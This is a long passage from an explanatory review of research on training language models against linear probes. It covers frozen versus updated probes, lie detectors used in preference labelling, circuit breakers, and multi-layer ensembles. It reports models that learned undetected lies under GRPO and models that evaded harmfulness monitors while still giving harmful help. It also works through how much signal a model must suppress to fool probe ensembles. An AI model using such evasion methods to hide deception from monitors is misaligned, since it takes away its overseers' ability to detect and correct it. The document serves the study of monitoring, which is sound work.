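Before fine-tuning, 22% of responses were toxic. Fine-tuning raised that share, and the penalty prevented little of the increase, even when it was made up to a thousand times stronger. Across 12 combinations of penalty strength and ways of using the ten probes, between 32% and 42% of responses were toxic. The AUROC of the training probes fell slightly. Wehner and Fritz believe that the scores fell together and stayed in much the same order, which would be the constant shift again.

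They conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary when developers can retrain their probes. The fine-tuning results support this, as a new probe reached an AUROC of 0.973 after training with one probe, and using ten gave no advantage. The DPO results fit less well, because ten probes raised the held-out AUROC from 0.938 to 0.994 and retraining did not close the gap. A new probe on the one-probe model reached only 0.926. Under the bell-curve model, an AUROC of 0.926 means catching 39% of toxic responses at 1% false positives, while 0.992 means catching 86%.

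The two findings are compatible if the question is whether toxicity can still be detected, because an AUROC of 0.926 is well above chance. A developer who needs a strict threshold would have good reason to want the ten-probe result if it is real. That is uncertain, because Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with one random seed and describe their results as noisy. Noise may also explain why the number is smaller for new probes than for held-out ones.

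Geometry gives some reason to expect only a modest benefit from more frozen probes at one layer. Suppose L probes have weight vectors of length 1, and every pair has cosine similarity c. The shortest shift that lowers all their scores by one point goes against the average of the vectors. The product of each vector with that average is c + (1 − c)/L, which is also the average's squared length, so the shift has length

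1 / √(c + (1 − c)/L)

The shift needed to evade one probe has length 1. With c = 0.25, a single shift of length 1.75 evades ten probes, even though they point in quite different directions, and length 2 would be enough for any number of probes. These lengths measure only how far the activations have to move, not how much ability the model would lose. A longer shift could be just as harmless as a short one if later layers cancel it.

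All ten probes read layer 20, so the experiment does not test whether a probe at another layer could still detect a signal hidden at layer 20. It also does not show whether training the model against probes at several layers would reduce its abilities more or change its behaviour more. The sets of 16 harmfulness probes, all at layer 19, have the same limitation.

### Using a lie detector only to label data

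A developer can also keep the probe out of the loss, as Wehner and Fritz did with DPO. Cundy and Gleave tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, using a lie detector to help people label training data. They assumed that cheap labellers prefer a lie unless the detector flags it, in which case an expensive labeller reviews it. They built a dataset of 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive response, and used 5% to train the detector, a linear probe at the middle layer.

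The simulated labellers valued an undetected lie at 2, a true answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1. The chance of preferring the lie to the truth was e^2/(e^2 + e^1), or 73%, if the detector missed it and 12% if the detector caught it. A reward model learned from these choices, and the language model then learned from the reward model. If the detector catches a share r of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns an average of

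2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

Lying earns the model more than the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if r, the share of lies the detector catches, is below one third. A detector that catches half of all lies should therefore make honesty the better-rewarded choice, unless the model learns which lies the detector misses.

The model did learn this when it trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model writes several responses to each prompt and the better-rated ones become more likely. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the model's responses were deceptive. With DPO, which trained the model on the existing pairs instead of its own responses, the share of deceptive responses stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. These three models show the contrast.

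| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught in labelling | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Evasion therefore depended on exploration, a weak detector and a weak KL penalty. In this case, the penalty kept the model close to a version that was already fairly honest. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of responses were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. With the weakest penalties, the writing also deteriorated until every response followed the same cautious template.

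This kind of evasion differs from the shift that made the frozen harmfulness probes fail. Cundy and Gleave always computed the detector's score by running the response through the original model, so changes inside the trained model could not affect it. The trained model could lower the score only by wording its lies differently, and this only partly hid them. Many undetected lies still scored well above true answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms.

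In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters. They used on-policy reinforcement learning and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its starting point. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the labelled data, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% in the largest. These rates can exceed the detector's 1% miss rate on the labelled data because the trained models wrote new lies and the researchers measured all models with one stricter threshold instead of the one used in labelling.

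The researchers also refitted the probe on the trained models' activations. This changed the measured rates of undetected deception by no more than the normal variation between runs, so a fresh probe of the same kind recovered no hidden signal.

Larger models had better detectors, but that may not be the main reason for the favourable trend. At lower levels of detector recall, the larger models' reward models were also better at recognising and preferring undetected lies. In the experiments, a model's final rate of undetected deception depended about equally on the reward model's preference for undetected lies and on how often the model had deceived before reinforcement learning, which was less often for larger models. The result is encouraging for the whole procedure, but it doesn't show that a probe on a larger model is harder to evade.

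A version that skipped the expensive review and penalised every flagged response worked about as well when false alarms were rare. The evidence for both versions comes from one dataset. As Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge, the lies in it always contradict something in the conversation, so a monitor that reads the text could catch them more easily than a probe could.

### The dispute over training on model internals

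Some researchers think that developers should not train models against probes at all. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes the best-known statement of this position, from 2025, in which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique". On this view, developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model reached it or on the tools they use to find out. They need those tools to detect misbehaviour, and training on them would teach the model to defeat them. Byrnes also quotes a similar argument made by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2022, that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

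The debate has become more practical since Goodfire, an interpretability company, took up the idea. Its *intentional design* proposal is to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data. In February 2026, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda responded to critics of such work. He argued that all training applies pressure to some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that whether internal measures are more fragile than outputs is an empirical question. Training usually finds the easiest solution, so evading a probe only has to be harder than behaving well, not impossible.

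The results with frozen probes match Mowshowitz's warning almost exactly. The loss reached zero, the harmful behaviour continued, and the original probe became useless at its old threshold. But the prediction that developers would rapidly lose the ability to see what is going on did not come true. New linear probes worked about as well as before in the runs with frozen probes, and they still worked after training with updated probes.

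The results also fit Nanda's argument about the easiest solution. Against a frozen probe, the easiest solution was a shift that left behaviour unchanged. That no longer worked when the probe was updated, and changing the response became easier than hiding its harmfulness. But Nanda expected regularly retraining the probe to be more dangerous than freezing it. If a model adapts to a frozen probe, developers can probably fit another one afterwards, whereas repeated refitting puts pressure on the model to become unreadable to every probe of that kind. So far, updated probes have done better than Nanda feared. There are two partial exceptions: one version lost signal at some later layers, and in the image model of Fel and colleagues, a regularly updated penalty removed a concept even from non-linear probes.

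The training runs were also short. The harmfulness runs lasted 50 steps and the honesty runs 30, or about 800 and 480 prompts. These runs show that updated probes can change behaviour before they make a model unreadable, but they give little idea of what would happen over a commercial model's much longer training.

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz that the straightforward method is almost certainly a bad idea for language models. He sees more promise in designs where the probe affects the reward without giving training a direct way to alter the representations the probe reads. Using a lie detector only for labels is a limited step in that direction. Byrnes warns that if a model happens to produce deception that the probe misses, the reward will still reinforce it. This matches what Cundy and Gleave found with GRPO, where the model tried many responses and the lies that escaped detection became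 more common.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether developers can check the model another way. In the harmfulness experiments, a separate system checked the responses, and without it the frozen runs would have looked like a complete success. Toxicity and harmful instructions are easy to recognise in text. But developers most want to train on internals when the text does not reveal the problem, as with the two models that gave the same denial when only one was lying. In such cases, they would need a held-out probe or some other test of behaviour, and would have to show that training had not weakened that test too.

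## How do representation rerouting and later fine-tuning change what probes can read?

The experiments so far used a probe's score in training, but training without a probe can also change what a probe reads. Representation rerouting is a safety method that deliberately changes a model's activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on harmful data can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Both matter to a developer who fits probes to a model and then trains it further, or lets customers do so.

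### How circuit breakers work

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation rerouting. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the model can still write harmful text if something bypasses the refusal. Rerouting changes the activations the model uses to write such text, so that a harmful answer turns into nonsense partway through.

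The method uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored language model. The retain set contains text on which the model should stay the same, such as ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers also added examples of refusals, so that the model would keep refusing as before.

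Let h be the original model's activation for a token and h′ the activation of the model in training. Each set has its own loss:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of h and h′)

retain loss = length of h′ − h

The first loss falls to zero when the new activation on harmful text is at right angles to the old one. The maximum keeps the loss from going below zero, so training doesn't push the activation towards the opposite direction. The second loss keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, and trained small additional weight matrices in layers 0 to 20.

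The balance between the losses changes over the T steps of training. At step t,

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

For Llama, α was 10 and T was 150, so the weight on the rerouting loss fell from 10 at the start to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the weight on the retain loss rose from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. The retain loss can start with no weight because the model has not changed yet.

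In the toy example, the harmful activation starts at (2, 0, 2), where its cosine similarity with itself is 1. If it has become (2, 1, 0) halfway through training, its dot product with the original is 4. The two vectors have lengths √5 and √8, so their cosine similarity is 4/√40, or 0.63. If a harmless activation has meanwhile moved from (0, 1, 2) to (0, 1, 1), the retain loss is 1, and the total loss is 7.5 × 0.63 + 2.5 × 1, or about 7.2. If the harmful activation ends up at (2, 0, −2), its dot product with the original is 4 − 4 = 0, so the rerouting loss is zero.

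### Robustness and garbled answers

In the original results, averaged over ten tests, nine of them attacks, rerouting cut the share of harmful requests that the models complied with from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, fell by less than 0.1 for both models. Rerouting protected best against kinds of harm that resembled the training data.

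Later tests with attacks adapted to circuit breakers found failures. Researchers still use circuit breakers as a standard comparison, as in *TraceRouter++* (2026), but evaluations of them disagree. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports a safety rate for Llama 3 of 65% with circuit breakers and 84% without them. However, it describes the method as mapping harmful inputs to a fixed refusal direction, which is not what Zou and colleagues did, so it may have tested a different method.

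Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, found that with circuit breakers, none of the attacks developed on other models succeeded on Llama 3 and only 1% succeeded on Mistral. But circuit breakers also affected harmless requests. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, 77.1% of the Llama model's answers and 22.1% of the Mistral model's were garbled. Training against updated probes also left some models writing disrupted text.

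This damage barely showed up on standard benchmarks. The Llama model's MT-Bench score fell by only 0.18. Zou and colleagues had found unnecessary refusals, including garbled ones, on 6.2% of ordinary user requests, up from 2.2%. That rate is compatible with the 77.1% that Wertheizer and colleagues reported if rerouting mostly disrupts requests that resemble harmful ones. But they trained their own versions and were promoting a rival method, so their figure may not apply to the original model.

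### Changing the model or reading it

A probe reads an activation without changing it, so the model can still complete a harmful answer that the probe misses. Rerouting doesn't flag harmful answers but is meant to make them incoherent. Zou and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same training data. They fitted probes to layer 16 of Mistral and the last layer of Llama, and replaced an answer with a refusal as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. They set the thresholds so that the probes had about as many false positives on ordinary requests as rerouting did.

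| Safeguard | Mistral, harmful compliance | Llama, harmful compliance | Mistral, ordinary requests refused | Llama, ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 32.6% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| Small neural network probe | 14.3% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% | 3.4% | 6.2% |

Rerouting did best on average over these five tests, but a single linear probe provided most of the benefit. The comparison favours the probes because the attackers did not know about them and did not try to lower their scores. The comparison also leaves out harmless requests that sound harmful, where rerouting later produced so much garbled text.

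### Old and new probes on a rerouted model

No published experiment seems to have tested a probe fitted before rerouting, unchanged, on the rerouted model. The rerouting loss alone does not determine what the result would be. The table applies the toy probe, with w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −1 and a threshold of 2.8, to several activations that could replace (2, 0, 2).

| New activation | Cosine similarity with (2, 0, 2) | Old probe's score | Alarm? |
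|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 2), unchanged | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.63 | 2 | No |
| (2, 0, −2) | 0 | 2 | No |
| (4, 0, −4) | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| (0, 3, 0) | 0 | −4 | No |

The last three activations all have a rerouting loss of zero, but the old probe scores them very differently. Rerouting turns an activation away from its own earlier direction, which only partly matches the probe's direction. The score also depends on the activation's length, and doubling (2, 0, −2) is enough to trigger the alarm. In the examples Zou and colleagues examined, activations often became much longer after rerouting, although the loss does not control their length. An old probe could therefore miss rerouted text or score it even higher than before.

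The outcome probably also depends on the layer. In the same examples, activations changed sharply from layer 10 onwards but hardly at all at layer 5. An old probe at layer 5 should therefore work about as well as before, though a probe that early may never have been accurate. These examples also cover only a few prompts.

A probe refit after rerouting should have an easier task, because rerouting moves harmful activations and holds harmless ones in place. The only direct evidence comes from *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025). They trained small neural networks to tell tokens in the circuit breaker set from tokens in the retain set. Accuracy on held-out tokens was 99.9% for the rerouted Llama model and 99.7% for the original. When they reduced the activations to two dimensions, the two sets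 were clearly separate in the rerouted model but overlapped heavily in the original.

These results show that rerouting left the two sets easy to tell apart, but the test was easy to pass. Rerouting had trained the model to separate these same texts, and the held-out tokens may have come from the same responses as the training tokens. The probes were also non-linear, and they read layer 20 of the rerouted model but the last layer of the original.

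Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe to detect when rerouting has taken effect, so that the system can stop the output and explain why. A developer might also want to keep the old probe, because harmful text unlike the circuit breaker set may never be rerouted, and its activations would then still resemble those the old probe was trained to detect.

### How far ordinary fine-tuning moves the signal

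To judge whether rerouting or harmful data has changed a signal unusually much, we need a comparison with ordinary training. Tsatsos (2026) provides one in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models, which have had no chat training, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a distilled model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples selected with a stronger reasoning model.

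The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. But AUROC on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests that share alarming words, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

A turn of this size does little harm because most of the gap between the two classes still lies along w, the only direction the probe measures. If the gap turns by an angle θ and the classes are equally spread in every direction, the probe keeps cos θ of their separation, or 87% at 30 degrees. Under the bell-curve model, a separation of 2 would fall to 1.73, AUROC from 0.92 to 0.89, and recall at 1% false positives from 37% to 28%. On the distilled models, Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than their angles predicted. This may be because part of the turn was in directions the probes do not measure.

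Directions unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts in the distilled models, so a turn of 30 degrees is normal after this kind of training and does not suggest that a model has learned to hide anything.

The probes' thresholds were less stable than their AUROC. At the default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless requests that sound alarming on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. A developer who reuses a probe after fine-tuning should at least set a new threshold.

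### Readable harmfulness after refusal fails

Fine-tuning on harmful data changes behaviour far more, but linear probes can still separate harmful from harmless requests. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three coding models on harmful examples. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. The researchers fitted new linear probes at every layer, using the last token of 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. In the late layers, AUROC stayed above 0.97 for all three models, and the curves across layers closely matched those from before fine-tuning.

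These probes were refit, so they show only that the information is still there in linear form. Tian and colleagues point out that the original safety mechanism may still have changed. The probes were also applied to the request before the model had written anything, so their results don't show whether the model was about to refuse.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen probes on six models from four families. The models refused at least 91% of harmful requests before harmful fine-tuning and at most 6% afterwards. A probe fitted to the original model at one of four depths still had an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995 on the fine-tuned model. But at its original threshold, its accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of 72 tests. The scores had shifted in the same direction past the fixed threshold, as they did when models were trained against frozen probes.

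Lee and colleagues tried to repair the thresholds using only harmless requests, setting each threshold to flag about 5% of them. The table gives the resulting accuracy for three of the models, with ranges over three training runs. Two-thirds of the test requests were harmful, so flagging every request would score 67%.

| Model | Probe at 30% of depth | 45% | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81–89% | 79–87% | 69–77% | 72–74% |
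| OLMo-2-7B | 96–97% | 88–91% | 72–75% | 63–70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84–94% | 81–92% | 45–73% | 76–83% |

Probes at earlier layers held up better in all three models. This is some evidence that the same training can disrupt probes at different depths to different degrees, so a monitor with only late probes would have been disrupted more than a multi-layer ensemble. But the data used to fit the probes included the test requests. In a stricter test on Llama, with separate requests for fitting, calibration and testing, new thresholds raised average balanced accuracy only from 0.60 to 0.71.

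A high AUROC may also be weak evidence of safety training. Lee and colleagues fitted probes to three base models that had never learned to refuse, and the probes reached AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the corresponding chat models. Most of what the probes read was therefore present before safety training, and a model can represent a request as harmful without using that information to refuse. A classifier given only the words of the requests reached about 0.84, so some of the probes' signal could come from vocabulary.

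### When the damage moves to other layers

Lee and colleagues also looked for the layers where harmful fine-tuning disrupts refusal. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original's, for every token. If the fine-tuned model then refuses, its later layers can still produce a refusal from the original activations, so the changes that stopped it from refusing lie at or before that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful requests, while replacing them at layer 15 restored it on 77% to 91%.

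If refusal depends on the layers up to that point, a developer could defend it by freezing them and letting customers train only the rest. When Lee and colleagues froze those layers and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples, refusal still fell to between 0% and 4% in all six models. They then remeasured how deep a replacement had to be to restore at least half of the refusals that the original model's activations could produce.

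| Model | Layers in model | Recovery depth, nothing frozen | Last frozen layer | Recovery depth after freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 17 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 32 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 15–18 | 16 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 19 | 20 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 31 | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 36–40 | 39 | 43 |

Part of this shift is unavoidable. Frozen layers are identical in the two models, so replacing their activations changes nothing, and the recovery depth must lie above the last frozen layer. But in Llama it was about ten layers above, so the damage did not simply collect in the first layer that could still change. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left the recovery depth at 15. Fine-tuning disrupted refusal at its usual depth when it could change the layers there, and at a much later layer when those were frozen.

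The depth at which refusal could be restored moved, but this need not be the depth at which a probe reads harmfulness best. With layers 0 to 17 of Llama frozen, a probe at layer 14 would give any request the same score as before training, yet the model would refuse at most 1% of harmful requests. Freezing the layers below a probe prevents training from changing its scores on a given text, but it does not make the later layers act on what the probe detects. A probe at layer 14 would also miss a deceptive plan that the model forms only at layer 25.

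The defence gave some protection. When only 5% of the training examples were harmful, as might happen by accident, the frozen Llama model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned its intended task. Even when all the data was harmful, a separate classifier rated fewer of the answers unsafe in all six models. Many answers repeated the request and then criticised it, which did not count as a refusal but gave no harmful help.

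These findings complicate an argument by Wertheizer and colleagues. Their method trains a model so that its activations on harmful requests at one layer no longer resemble another model's. The method worked best at the middle layer, and using several layers did not improve it, so they infer that the relevant structure sits in a narrow band of layers. Lee and colleagues also found a narrow band, but freezing it did not preserve the behaviour when training could change the layers above. Lee and colleagues varied the frozen region in detail only on Llama, with one set of harmful data and at most 100 examples, so the size of the shift may differ with other models or data.

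## Do more layers make evasion more expensive?

When Lee and colleagues froze one band of layers, fine-tuning disrupted refusal at another. Similarly, a signal hidden from one probe might remain at a layer that nobody monitors. Probes at every layer would cover that layer too, but they deter evasion only if hiding the signal everywhere puts the model at some disadvantage.

### The evasion cost curve

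Evasion cost is what a model must give up to push a monitor's recall down to a stated level. To see whether layers matter, researchers could fix that level, say 10% recall at a 1% false positive rate, and plot the capability a model loses against the number of layers L that the monitor reads:

cost(L) = original capability − best capability of any model that keeps the monitored behaviour and has recall of 10% or less

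Evasion should keep getting harder as more layers are probed if each layer is a separate obstacle, but adding layers should make little difference if the probes all detect much the same signal.

Capability loss is easy to confuse with two other quantities. The table gives invented results for a model that originally scored 80% on a coding test and lied in 90% of conversations in another test. In every run, the monitor catches at most 10% of the lies that remain.

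| Layers read | Coding score | Training steps | Conversations with a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 200 | 90% |
| 4 | 79% | 5,000 | 90% |
| 16, first run | 72% | 20,000 | 90% |
| 16, second run | 80% | 400 | 3% |

Probing four layers instead of one makes evasion 25 times slower to learn but doesn't reduce the model's capabilities any further. The extra training matters to an attacker with a small budget, but once a model has learned to evade the probes, it keeps that ability however long the training took. In the second run with 16 layers, the model mostly stopped lying, which is what the developer wanted, so that run doesn't belong on the curve.

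*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports that training a model to be easier to monitor raised the search needed for evasion 64-fold, from 256 steps to 16,384, and lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 95% to 35%. The monitor's recall still fell to zero. Neither the extra search nor the lower success rate measures how much capability was lost.

Experiments can only put an upper limit on how difficult evasion is, because a training run finds one way to evade a monitor and not necessarily the easiest. Measurements could therefore overstate how quickly the difficulty rises as layers are added. As with Elazar and Goldberg's ten adversaries, some of the apparent increase may come from unstable training.

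The curve also doesn't have to rise far to be useful. Suppose a model would lose two points of reward by giving up lies, one point by evading a single probe, and three by evading 16. With 16 probes, evasion is still possible, but the model loses less reward by being honest.

### Counting directions

The simplest argument against more layers making evasion much harder is that each probe restricts the model's activations very little. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, and a linear probe measures one direction. The model can change the activation in the other 4,095 dimensions without affecting the probe's score. A random change typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with the probe's direction, so most changes barely affect the score.

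Adding layers doesn't change the fraction of dimensions that the monitor measures. With a probe at each of Llama's 32 layers, it measures 32 of 131,072 dimensions, which is still one in 4,096.

Some ways of combining layers restrict the model even less. A monitor that averages raw scores or concatenates activations computes one weighted sum, and only that sum has to stay below the threshold. Suppose three layers score 4, 1 and −0.5, and the alarm sounds when the average exceeds 1. The average is 1.5, but if the third score falls to −2, the average falls to 1 and the alarm stops. The first probe still scores 4, so the any-probe rule would catch this response. Hollinsworth and colleagues' LinearEnsemble partly avoids the problem by turning each score into a probability, so that no single layer can lower the average of six by more than one sixth. The combining rule could therefore matter as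 much as the number of layers for how hard evasion is.

The counting argument still applies even after refitting the probes. By the equal-means theorem, an edit along a single direction can hide a two-class concept from logistic regression at one layer.

Training against 16 probes at one layer lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, no more than training against one. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the Mistral models trained against one frozen probe and against 16 both scored 0.54, down from 0.56 before training. The two Llama models both scored 0.60, down from 0.61. The researchers had selected versions that kept at least 95% of the original ability, so a large loss could not have shown up. Still, the models continued to give harmful help within that limit.

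The argument wrongly treats all directions as equally important. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from every layer badly damaged LLaMA's predictions, while removing the same number of random directions did almost nothing. The model also can't freely use every unmonitored dimension. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports that attempts to turn activations almost at right angles to their usual directions led to mostly incoherent text. The difficulty of evasion depends on how much the model's other work relies on the directions it has to change, and the number of probes is a poor measure of that.

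### What later layers still need

The argument for a larger effect starts from the fact that a model has to use the information it hides. In the earlier four-point example, the product of the two entries revealed deception that logistic regression could not detect. Suppose the first entry is 1 when the true answer to a question is yes and −1 when it is no, and the second is 1 when the model is about to say no and −1 when it is about to say yes. The product is then 1 exactly when the model is about to lie.

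Once a model has computed its answer, it needs no separate signal of deception, because the lie exists only as a mismatch between that answer and the truth, and the model already represents both. Linear probes on later layers might therefore find little to detect, and adding more of them there would not make evasion any harder.

Before that point, some layer has to reverse the true answer, and it must get the intention to do so from somewhere, usually the residual stream. If a probe reads the stream there, the intention has to be encoded in a form the probe can't use, and the layer has to decode it. Decoding takes extra computation, which in the four-point example was two neurons, the units that apply a non-linear function inside a layer.

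If the model decoded the intention once and wrote the result to the residual stream for later layers, a probe at the next layer would detect it. To stay hidden from probes at every layer, the model has to decode the intention again in each layer that uses it and apply it in the same step, which takes more neurons than decoding alone.

Decoding a single yes-or-no signal separately in every layer would still take few neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, and the decoding would use 64 of the total of about 459,000. A plan with many parts, where each step builds on the last, should be harder to hide. A model normally does such work by writing intermediate results to the residual stream, and if those results reveal the plan, the model has to hide them too or do several steps within one layer.

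This makes the spacing of the probes important. Six probes spread from 30% to 90% of an 80-layer model are nearly ten layers apart. Between two of them, the model has room to decode a signal, use it and hide it again. Fel and colleagues found that an image model needed only two layers to make an erased background readable again. Adding probes might therefore make evasion only slightly harder until the probes are close together.

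### How much of the signal has to go

The number of layers also affects how far the signal must fall at each layer to evade the monitor. Suppose training halves the separation between deceptive and harmless responses in the earlier bell-curve model, from 2 to 1 at every layer. A single probe's recall at 1% false positives falls from 37% to 9%. A monitor that averages the scores of 16 probes still catches about 95% of deceptive responses if the probes' errors are independent, but only about 11% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

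The same formula gives the reduction needed to reach a chosen recall. For 10% recall, the averaged scores must have a separation of about 1.04. With L probes and correlation r, the separation left at each layer can therefore be at most

1.04 × √(r + (1 − r)/L)

Dividing by the original 2 gives the share of the signal that can remain. The table shows the share that has to go.

| Probes averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
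|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| 4 | 74% | 59% | 52% |
| 8 | 82% | 61% | 53% |
| 16 | 87% | 62% | 53% |
| 32 | 91% | 62% | 53% |

When the probes' errors are strongly correlated, a model that can already evade one probe has to suppress only slightly more of the signal to evade 32. Going from one probe to four accounts for about three-quarters of that increase. The decoding argument predicts the opposite pattern, in which closely spaced probes matter most.

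Even the column for independent errors doesn't guarantee that the probes are hard to evade, because r measures how correlated their errors are, not whether their signals share a source. If one early layer writes a signal that all 16 probes read, a single change there can halve that signal at every layer. A high r therefore counts against an ensemble, but a low r doesn't show that it is hard to evade.

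The table also doesn't measure how much capability a model loses when it reduces the signal. If the probes are frozen and their thresholds are fixed, a constant shift can lower every score by the required amount without removing any information. Removing 87% of a signal that the model depends on could harm its capability far more.

### What direct tests found

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* showed that the recall of harmfulness probes could fall from 100% to 0% while 90% of harmful requests still succeeded. However, the model got worse at writing SQL database queries as evasion covered more layers. In *Neural Chameleons*, McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) found that ensembles of probes over four and eight layers reduced evasion but did not eliminate it.

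Gupta and Jenner found in *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) that monitors that took the highest token score or used attention resisted evasion, while those that took the mean or median did not. In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026), Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani found that combining different types of probe also constrained evasion, but they doubt that this would be enough against a model that developed the ability to evade naturally. In a toy network built for a simple calculation, pressure from probes at several layers gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and concealment than pressure at one layer.

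The SQL result comes closest to measuring how much performance a language model loses when it tries to evade monitors on more layers. For all four types of monitor, performance fell as the number of layers rose, with 95% confidence intervals for the correlation lying between −0.57 and −0.92. For three of the four, the monitor's recall showed no clear relationship with the number of layers, so the models lost performance without evading any better. For the fourth, recall rose with the number of layers, so the model lost performance and was also caught more often.

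That is evidence that performance falls further as a model evades more layers, but it doesn't show that the number of layers was the cause. A monitor with n layers read the first n of the model's 26, so monitors with more layers also read deeper ones. Depth alone can make a large difference. When Gupta and Jenner tested single layers of a 32-layer model, probes at layers 10, 18 and 24 missed 26% to 34% of harmful responses, while those at layers 4 and 30 missed at least 90%. Some of the extra performance loss in the SQL tests may therefore come from reaching the middle layers, which a monitor could read with far fewer probes. The correlations also measure how consistently performance fell, not how much it fell.

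The harmfulness monitors whose recall fell to zero mostly averaged scores over many layers too, so reading many layers does not by itself prevent evasion. The two results probably differ because of the task. A willing model can easily follow a harmful request, and the grader gives most successful answers high marks. SQL is hard enough for a two-billion-parameter model that a small disturbance produces wrong answers. This fits the expectation that hiding information reduces performance more when the model has to do several steps of work with it.

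McGuinness and colleagues report only small changes on standard benchmarks, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues report losses of at most 3.4 percentage points. They may have found so little damage because those benchmarks test general knowledge and arithmetic, not the behaviour the model was hiding. In the SQL experiment, the monitor was looking for SQL writing, and the model still wrote SQL, but more of it was wrong. If the same pattern holds for sabotage or deception, evasion might make a model worse at them without lowering its test scores, and measuring the damage with general benchmarks would miss this.

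The remaining studies provide less evidence about layers. McGuinness and colleagues show that larger ensembles kept more of their recall, but they do not show how much capability a model would lose in reducing an eight-layer ensemble's recall to that of a single probe. Lyons Keenan and colleagues combined different types of probe at one layer. Their result suggests that a monitor can benefit from using varied probes without reading more layers, though they also found signs that the protection depended on how they had trained their models.

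The finding that probes using the highest token score are robust needs a similar qualification. In one model, a probe using that rule missed over 99% of responses after training, but the harmful answers had dropped to the lowest possible grade for usefulness. By the definition used here, the model had lost the behaviour rather than evaded the probe. Against attention probes, the model stayed harmful, but the probes still caught about 98% or more of its responses.

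In all of these language-model studies, the researchers deliberately sought evasion and usually rewarded the model or input for preserving the monitored behaviour. That reward rules out behaving well, which was easier than evasion when other researchers trained models against updated probes. The successes show that evasion is possible and put an upper limit on how difficult it is, but they give little idea of how often ordinary training would lead to it. The failures are also hard to interpret. As Gupta and Jenner acknowledge, a monitor may keep working only because the training was too weak to beat it.

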